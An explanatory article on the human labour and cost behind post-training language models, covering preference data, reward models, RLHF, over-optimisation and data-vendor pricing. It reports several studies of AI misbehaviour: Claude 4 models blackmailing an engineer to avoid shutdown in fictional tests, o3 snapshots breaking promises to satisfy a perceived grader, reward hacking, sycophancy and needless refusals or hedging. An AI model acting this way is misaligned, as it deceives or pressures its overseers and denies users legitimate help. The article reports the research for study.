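# The labour cost of turning language models into reliable assistants

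## What work turns a text predictor into an assistant?

A large language model is a program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given passage. It learns this from an enormous body of documents, in a phase called pretraining. The result, a pretrained model or base model, can continue almost any kind of writing but makes a poor assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and similar products are pretrained models that have gone through a second phase, post-training, in which they learn to answer questions, follow instructions and turn down some requests.

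Post-training needs people as well as computers. People write questions and good answers to them, judge which of two answers is better, draw up tests and grading criteria, write instructions for other workers, and choose what goes into the training set. "Shaping" is a plain word for this work and the training that uses it. Published figures for the cost of a model mostly cover computing, so it helps to know what people do at each stage.

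### A model that only continues text

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) traces the problem to the pretraining objective. Pretraining adjusts the model to make each token (a word or part of a word) in a real document as likely as possible, given the tokens before it. That objective has no term for what a user wants.

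*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by one of the builders of the open assistant model Tülu 3, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, John McCain's later defeat, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline under a gambling law, a convention on plant varieties, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same base model, answers in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and held office from January 20, 2001 to January 20, 2009.

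Both models had the fact, but the base model treated the prompt as the start of a web page and kept writing. A base model can do worse with a plain question. Lambert notes that it might respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because it is extending a list of questions.

### Example answers

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model to imitate example answers. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, and only the data changes. Each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and a template marks which words belong to the user and which to the assistant. The training software counts only errors on the answer, so the model learns to reproduce the answers and not the prompts.

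In the early recipes, people wrote most of these examples, and about ten thousand were enough for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard sequence of stages. Tülu 3 used around a million, most of them written by other models. Lambert thinks stronger models now write better example answers than most people can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. That leaves the difficult tasks and the prompts to human writers. The prompts matter because they determine which topics the model is trained on.

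Even when a model does most of the writing, people may still write the first examples and check the results. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model to reason at length before answering. An earlier version had produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Human annotators rewrote some of it in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it using their versions as examples, and people checked all of its output. Later, annotators also verified the reasoning a model had written for everyday, non-mathematical requests.

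### Comparisons

Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, and the next stage takes advantage of this. A data worker (a person paid to write, compare, grade or check such material) reads a prompt and two answers from the model, then marks which is better. The records of these choices are called preference data. The rating scale often has five points, running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties.

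Lambert describes two features of this work that affect how much of it a developer needs. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, not correct, so a worker can produce useful data even when choosing between two wrong answers. The comparisons also work best when the answers come from the model in training, or a close relative of it, because each model has its own tendencies and makes its own mistakes. Preference data therefore becomes less useful as the model changes, which gives a developer who has just improved a model some reason to collect more. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

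Somebody also has to tell the workers what "better" means. Buyer and seller usually agree on a long document that sets out priorities and awkward cases, but the amount of guidance has varied. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes from two 2022 projects that gave quite different instructions, though it classes both as treating annotators' judgements as evidence. Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", and hoped that variety and numbers would make up for lighter checking. DeepMind asked its annotators whether an answer had broken particular rules, such as one against giving financial advice. Anthropic's approach puts the workers' own sense of harm into the data, while DeepMind's leaves more of the judgement to whoever writes the rules, and writing them becomes a substantial piece of work.

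### From comparisons to a score

No developer could pay people to judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores the answers instead. A reward model is a language model altered to produce a single number for any prompt and answer, where a higher number means people would probably like the answer more.

The standard method rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength p, and that answer i beats answer j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If we write each strength as e^r, where r is a score that can take any value, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training then minimises this quantity, the loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

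loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r(chosen) is the reward model's score for the answer the worker preferred, and r(rejected) is its score for the other answer to the same prompt. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the logarithm is natural. The minus sign makes the loss positive, and the loss shrinks towards zero as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other's.

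Suppose a worker compares two explanations of opportunity cost and prefers the one with an example. If the reward model currently scores that explanation 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The predicted probability of the worker's choice is σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the worker had preferred the other explanation, the difference would be −1.5, the probability about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70.

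Under the same formula, each comparison shifts the two scores in proportion to 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.18 when the worker agrees with the reward model and 0.82 when the worker disagrees, so a surprising choice moves the reward model about four and a half times as far as an expected one. This helps when the worker has noticed something the reward model does not account for, but a tired worker who clicks the wrong button on an easy pair causes the same large shift.

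The worker may have read two long answers, checked some facts and marked a strong preference on an eight-point scale, but the reward model is usually trained only on which answer the worker preferred.

### Reinforcement learning

The developer now has a model that can answer questions and a second model, the reward model, that can score the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the first model generates several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Most recipes also subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

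The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what people like, and training will exploit the reward model's errors. In the final reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers used preference-based rewards for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. More steps risked reward hacking, where scores rise but the answers stop improving.

People do little during this stage beyond supplying prompts and watching for problems. They influence the result through the reward model, which was trained on comparisons made weeks or months earlier. A language model can make these comparisons instead of people (AI feedback).

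### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks need no reward model. If the task is to add up all the prime numbers below 20, a short program can look for 77 in the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is there and 0 if not. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program can run the function and check whether the tenth number is 55. Lambert, who worked on the project that named the method, calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

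*DeepSeek-R1* uses a version in which the model attempts each question 16 times. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets about −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. Many developers therefore test their questions first and keep those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A collection of questions presumably becomes less useful as models improve, and someone has to find or write harder ones.

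DeepSeek presents its method as removing the need for human-labelled reasoning steps, which seems right at least for the experimental version that skipped supervised fine-tuning. The method still needs problems, correct answers and tests. For programming, the company gathered 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from a similar site, AtCoder. The sites do not publish their test cases, so a DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests. The developers then checked these tests against solutions that contestants had already submitted, discarding any test that a known correct solution failed and keeping those that exposed flaws in known incorrect ones.

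Most office work has no single correct answer to check a response against, so developers use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading the answer to one particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some of its ten items are hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are broader principles, such as avoiding needless detail. A language model can grade an answer item by item, and the total serves as the reward.

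Models write many of these rubrics, but developers also buy them from people. The Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 凤凰网, 2026) describes a former freelance journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who did this work for Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on her project invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then wrote an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

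### Three ways the labour is hidden

To call this labour hidden can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

Published computing costs can leave out this labour. *DeepSeek-R1* is the clearest case. Its cost table totals 147,000 hours of processor time, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. One entry, "SFT data creation", accounts for 5,000 of those hours and $10,000. Despite its name, this entry covers only the processor time used while making the data, and the table has no entry for the annotators who rewrote and checked the reasoning. The table is accurately labelled in processor hours, but people who quote its total as the price of the model leave out the annotators' wages.

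Unnamed people may also do the work through vendors, the companies that recruit data workers and sell what those workers produce. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their training, quotes Anthropic as saying that it uses "several data work platforms", which engage and manage the workers on its projects. The workers may know just as little about the developer. Katya's managers called the buyer "the client" and never told her what the project was for. Academic research has a milder form of the same problem. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examined papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025 and found that they often leave out what annotators earned, who they were and how they were trained. It adds that a practice may have existed even if a paper does not report it.

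Finally, data workers may give time and take on risks for which nobody pays them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists waiting for work, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protection among the conditions of American data workers. A union co-published that report and has an interest in the matter, but *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), an academic paper, likewise describes annotation and content moderation as work that often goes to underpaid people in insecure jobs and exposes them to psychological harm. Workers also bear the risk that a project will be cancelled. Katya's project was paused two days after she started and then dropped, while she was saving for the deposit on a flat.

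Users contribute as well, though each of them does far less work. Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, and ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers so they can pick the better one, a task that data workers do for pay. Some companies train on this feedback, and others use it only to compare models. DeepSeek took some of the prompts for its helpfulness reward model from users who had agreed to share their data.

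## What does this work buy, and where does more of it stop helping?

OpenAI published how much data it used to train InstructGPT and what results it got. It started with GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough guide to its size), and hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three sets of training prompts.

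| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What the labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The labellers wrote fairly little. Their answers averaged 38 tokens for their own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. All the example answers, including those the researchers kept back for checking, total roughly 620,000 tokens, which is shorter than *War and Peace*. Each ranking gave the reward model several comparisons, since a ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties. But pairs from the same ranking overlap a lot, so they provide less information than the same number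 of separate judgements.

### A cheap-looking result

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should stick to the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had much the same preferences, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained it. InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic output than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language, and it did not do significantly better on tests for social bias.

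Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day.) For the largest InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (0.13% of the pretraining figure) and reinforcement learning took 60 (1.6%). Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for now and for their customers' kind of task, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

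The 1.6% compares only machine time, so it would be the same whatever the labellers earned. The paper says that collecting the data cost a fraction of what GPT-3 cost to train, which is quite plausible for 40 contractors, but its figures cover only computing. It gives no wage bill or count of hours. It also leaves out the cost of the researchers' time, though they screened the applicants, revised the labelling instructions during the project, and answered questions in a shared chat room. To save money, the researchers collected only one judgement for most comparisons.

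One experiment in the paper suggests that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse than one fine-tuned on about 13,000 of OpenAI's own examples, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to them 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections focus on tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison used prompts from OpenAI's customers, which favoured OpenAI's data, but a developer wants its model to do well on its own customers' prompts.

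### Training too hard against the reward model

Reward hacking, the problem that led DeepSeek to limit its preference-based rewards, makes the answers worse if training against a reward model goes on long enough. This is known as over-optimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Tracking the effect with human judges would have taken a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and checked how the gold model scored those answers.

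Their curves use a distance d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the tuned model's output has moved from the original model's. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms here and below. The gold score, measured from the starting model's average, followed these two formulas:

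best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how quickly real quality improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/2β. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, picking the best of about 147 answers gives d = 2 and a gain of 1.0. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of 0.75. The developer generates about 150 times as many answers and ends up with a worse one, even though the small reward model's score keeps rising.

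Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may give higher scores to longer answers at any length, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. Random error in the scores cannot explain the decline by itself, because under simple assumptions it makes the real gain smaller than the apparent gain but never reverses it.

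More labels help with this, up to a point. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. Larger reward models also did better. In these experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model acted like stopping the training early. It did not improve the best gold score achievable at a given distance from that model, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

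The other remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the improved model and train a new reward model, as Meta did in its 14 rounds for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. By that formula, 14 rounds would add about 2.6βd, and the first four would supply just over half of that gain. They derived the formula from their fitted curve, using some convenient assumptions, and did not test it experimentally.

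Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and fitted the results with the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

### What the next comparison adds

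Gao and colleagues could not find a tidy rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The data part of the rule comes from a short argument. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. They contain no information about any other answer, so a developer can at best pick out the best of those 2M. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 2M will on average lie no more than √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. For large M, this limit grows in proportion to √(log M), which doubles only when M is raised to the fourth power. At that rate, if 1,000 comparisons produce a certain improvement, twice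 that improvement takes a trillion.

The experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements. For the smallest model, the square-root-of-log curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line explained 57%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the flattening is much better established than its exact shape. The pattern held when the researchers added enough random noise to flip a third of the labels.

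No people took part in the experiment, so it cannot show what happens when labellers share a bias. The theory also assumes that the list of pairs is fixed in advance, which rules out the fresh rounds of comparisons described above. It covers only collecting more comparisons of the same kind, where the returns shrink very fast. That probably explains part of InstructGPT's success, because its labels were the first large batch, collected when additional labels helped most.

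A developer with few comparisons should also let training move the language model less far from its starting point. In this theoretical model, the sensible KL budget grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only a fixed amount of extra drift.

### Flattery and long answers

Both experiments treat the gold model's labels as the truth. Human labellers, however, may choose what only appears right, a further problem that Gao and colleagues point out but do not measure. Their example is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as though it was grasping a ball.

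Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, can arise in the same way. Suppose that raters, given two otherwise equal answers, pick the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model learns to score agreement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That looks harmless. But reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has a known ideal end point:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/λ)

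Here λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the odds of each agreeing answer over its rival rise by a factor of e^4.1, or about 58. A model that began by agreeing half the time would end up doing so 98% of the time. InstructGPT's λ was 0.02, an even weaker penalty, though real training stops well short of the ideal end point. So a mild preference among raters can become a consistent habit in the model. More comparisons from the same raters would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

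InstructGPT had a related fault, which was hedging too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the cause was their own instruction to labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Labellers may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. If so, following the instructions more carefully made the problem worse. The model also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. They attributed this to a shortage of such questions in the training set. They did not count how often either fault occurred, but they expected that having people deliberately search for the model's failures would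 greatly reduce both.

In other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models give very long answers even when a short one would have been better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested the obvious remedy, correcting the score for length. The correction changed the trade-off between drift and quality but did not cure over-optimisation, and might have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones. Presumably, training can still exploit other biases after one is corrected.

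Targeted work on a particular fault seems more promising. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working autonomously, found training fixes for ten categories of failure, including sycophancy. The results are from public benchmarks, which can only show improvement on what they test.

### Needless refusals

A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests can easily learn the wrong boundary. If the training data contains many refusals of questions about poisons and no such questions from worried parents, the word "poison" is enough to predict a refusal, and nothing in the data pushes the model to learn a subtler rule.

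Refusing even a small share of harmless requests affects many users, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses all of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It will refuse about ten harmless requests for every harmful one, yet it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests.

InstructGPT mostly avoided the problem by not training for refusals. Labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. As a result, the model usually followed instructions, even harmful ones. When a prompt asked for maximally biased output, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues planned to work on refusals next, and warned that a model might over-generalise and refuse innocuous instructions.

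Two of their measurements show that caution can make a model less useful even without refusal training. A score that counts only harm would miss this, because a model can do well on it by saying nothing. On a test that uses toxic openings, the model with only supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic, but labellers also liked its continuations least, possibly because they were very short or degenerate. When a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain of the answer, InstructGPT leaned towards being truthful and uninformative.

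The remedy is to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and to score helpfulness and harm together. This requires better labels more than additional ones, because the labeller has to know the context. Toxic text is harmful if a customer-service chatbot writes it, but a researcher may need it to train a filter. Ouyang and colleagues therefore thought developers should be able to adjust what a model refuses for each use. Labellers would then not have to find one answer that suits every product.

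### The alignment tax

Post-training changes the parameters that store what the model learned in pretraining, so it can damage abilities that developers didn't intend to change. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. It also matters commercially, because a high tax gives developers a reason to use the untuned model.

With InstructGPT, reinforcement learning lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completion, and on translation from French to English. The researchers responded by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the training, so that it maximised

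reward − λ × drift + γ × log-probability of pretraining text

where γ sets the weight of the old material. They used eight pretraining examples for each of 256,000 attempts at a prompt, or about two million in all. This reduced the losses on every test and took the model past GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still lagged on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked the answers about as much as before. Raising the drift penalty instead worked badly: it cut the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

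This remedy needs no extra labels, only computing power and text the developer already has. The evidence comes from a 2022 model and may not describe current ones well. More recently, Anthropic reported that the fixes Claude found did not degrade the models' capabilities, which suggests that a narrow repair can be made with little loss of capability.

### Whether training carries over

Nobody can label every situation a model will meet, so the value of an example depends heavily on how well the model generalises from it. Early results were encouraging, as InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about code even though more than 96% of its data was in English.

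The record is more mixed for models that act on their own. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report that in fictional tests the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of the relevant safety training was ordinary chat, without the tools, such as email, that the models had in the tests. The researchers concluded that the training had not covered this kind of situation, and that the models had fallen back on what they learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

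They then tried several training sets on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged across tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of example, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
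| More of the reasoned examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% is surprising because every example in that set showed the right behaviour in a situation very like the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour worked far better than showing the behaviour alone. The advice data consisted of simple conversations in which the user faced the dilemma, yet it did as well as a set 28 times its size. It also gave the best overall result on a broader audit. Training on near-copies of the test, by contrast, can suppress the bad behaviour without fixing its cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

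Most of the effect came from the quality of the data. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The researchers had also tried selecting examples with Anthropic's RLHF preference model, but this worked less well than using a language model with simple instructions. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in this setting. If they are right, paying for another batch of ordinary chat ratings would have helped little.

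Models wrote most of this material, so the human work was writing the constitution, designing the tests and trying many versions of the data. Kutasov and colleagues do not report how long that took. They caution that they mainly used small and mid-sized Claude models in their experiments, and that other companies may get different results.

OpenAI's results disagree in at least one respect with those of Kutasov and colleagues, who trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs. This training cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and they found that the benefit of such documents survived reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar method with other documents and another model. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in closely related tests, but the effect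 tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored much the same as models trained on documents about misaligned ones. Some of the disagreement may come from the later training, since Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this experiment was aimed at harmlessness and OpenAI's was aimed at reasoning.

Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of Claude, states in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the table above, where the most obvious training set hardly worked. Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out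 its reasoning. This limits what raters can do, however many there are, because they can judge only what the model writes.

### Learning to please the grader

Good behaviour in training may also fail to carry over because the model has learned to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, rather than what the developer wants. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

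Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 at different points during reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that preferred honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Each copy then attempted a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

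The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that favoured finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that favoured honesty. An earlier snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time. The supposed grader's influence therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. None of the snapshots had received safety training, so these figures do not show how the released o3 would behave. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

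When a model has learned the wrong lesson, developers usually add examples where the right and wrong lessons lead to different answers. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will be enough here, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will also earn full marks on the new examples. Better labels still help somewhat, because a careless grader who rewards answers that only look correct pushes the model away from what the developer intended. But even with flawless labels, the developer cannot tell from the scores whether the model has learned the intended lesson or has learned to guess what the grader wants.

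## What does one piece of human feedback cost?

According to Lambert, one human comparison of two answers costs a developer about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a language model's judgement costs under one cent. The human figures understate the cost of each comparison a developer ends up using, because developers discard some of the comparisons they buy. The worker's pay can be a fairly small part of the bill.

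### Buying a batch of comparisons

Lambert gives one buyer's account of purchasing human feedback when demand exceeded supply. He expects the process to become more automated.

Data vendors can organise only a limited number of people at once, so they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, and a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Vendors often discount the first batches in the hope of larger orders later. Their standard contracts often forbid the buyer to release the results openly, which may be one reason outsiders know so little about this market. Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has published all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. He also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

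The buyer and vendor then agree on the labelling instructions and a schedule. For mathematics and programming, the buyer has to book the work weeks ahead. A buyer who later realises it should wait for the next version of its model may find it hard to postpone, because the vendor has planned its workforce around the original dates.

Lambert gives an example of a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. At his prices, that would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons. The vendor delivers them weekly, with more of them towards the end. The two sides spend the first weeks mainly working out what they want and how to get it, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of these early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

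Calibration can take longer than that. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful answers, required 90% agreement in an inspection before accepting a batch of labels from its vendor. Agreement started at 60–70% and took two months to reach 88–92%. This was partly because the researchers' first definition of a harmful answer was too simple, and agreement rose by about 15% after they changed it. A six-week contract would have ended before the labels were good enough.

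The data ages as the model changes, so a team that cannot feed each batch straight into training soon owns judgements about answers its model no longer gives. A team doing this for the first time may reach the last weeks without seeing any improvement, and still have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks that developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model, and he regards this as a cost of doing business. *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) reports Alex Ratner, the head of the data-labelling company Snorkel AI, as saying that data needs relabelling over time to stay up to date. Ratner's company sells labelling, but Lambert's account from the buyer's side is consistent with his claim.

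### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company collected 1,418,091 human comparisons of model answers in 14 weekly batches. For each comparison, a worker wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose the better one, and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale.

| Batch | Comparisons | Average length of an example, in tokens |
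|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 604 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 |

The batches grew because Meta took on more workers and because the workers got faster with practice. The first four batches contain 6% of the comparisons and the last four contain 55%, so discarding early work loses relatively few comparisons. If weekly output on a six-week contract grew at the same rate as Meta's first six batches, throwing out the first two weeks would lose 12% of the comparisons, compared with a third if output were the same every week.

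Old comparisons keep some of their value. Meta gathered new ones before each round of tuning to keep the reward model accurate as the assistant changed, but it trained the final helpfulness reward model on all its helpfulness comparisons, old and new, mixed with safety data and older public datasets. It saw no sign that the public data did any harm.

The later comparisons were harder to make. The examples were longer, partly because Meta asked for longer conversations, and the answers were closer in quality. As the model improved, workers marked a much larger share of comparisons "negligibly better" or "unsure". Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as the worker 81% of the time when the worker had called it significantly better, but only 55% of the time when the difference was negligible, where chance would give 50%. A developer who pays the same for each comparison therefore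 gets less from it as the model improves.

Meta did not report what it paid. A collection of this size would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million at Lambert's 2026 prices. Meta found that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance, so the cheapest vendor may not be the best choice.

### From an hourly wage to a price

A vendor has to recruit people, test and train them, supervise them and check what they produce. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe an open dataset of ratings that the chip maker NVIDIA bought from Scale AI. At least two people reviewed every rating, on top of automated checks. The price has to cover those reviewers as well as the vendor's other costs and its profit. The buyer may also want several opinions on each pair of answers, and will reject some of the work. A simple formula combines all this:

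cost per usable label = (k × t × w) / (s × u)

A label here means the verdict on one pair, however many people contributed to it. k is the number of people who judge each pair, t is the hours each person takes per pair, w is their hourly pay, s is the share of the vendor's price that reaches them, and u is the share of labels the buyer keeps.

Suppose, for illustration, that two people judge each pair, each takes five minutes and earns $20 an hour, two-thirds of the vendor's price reaches them, and the buyer keeps 80% of the labels. Five minutes of one person's time costs $1.67, so two people cost $3.33. The vendor charges $5.00 for the pair, and because the buyer discards 20% of the labels, each usable one costs $6.25. A set of 100,000 usable labels costs $625,000. The $1.67 that one worker earns for one judgement is about 27% of the final price per label.

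Five minutes may be too short for one piece of feedback. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025), people took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. Simpler labels are much quicker. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying 8.3 cents for each label on a TikTok comment, which at about $12 an hour bought at most 25 seconds of work.

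Discards can far exceed 20%. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, hired 41 people on the research platform Prolific to decide what "they" referred to in a set of sentences. The work of 23 of them was too poor to use, but they still had to be paid, which raised the cost from $40.98 per 100 labels to $93.33 per 100 usable ones. A few local students cost $68.75 per 100, which was more than the Prolific workers before discards but less after.

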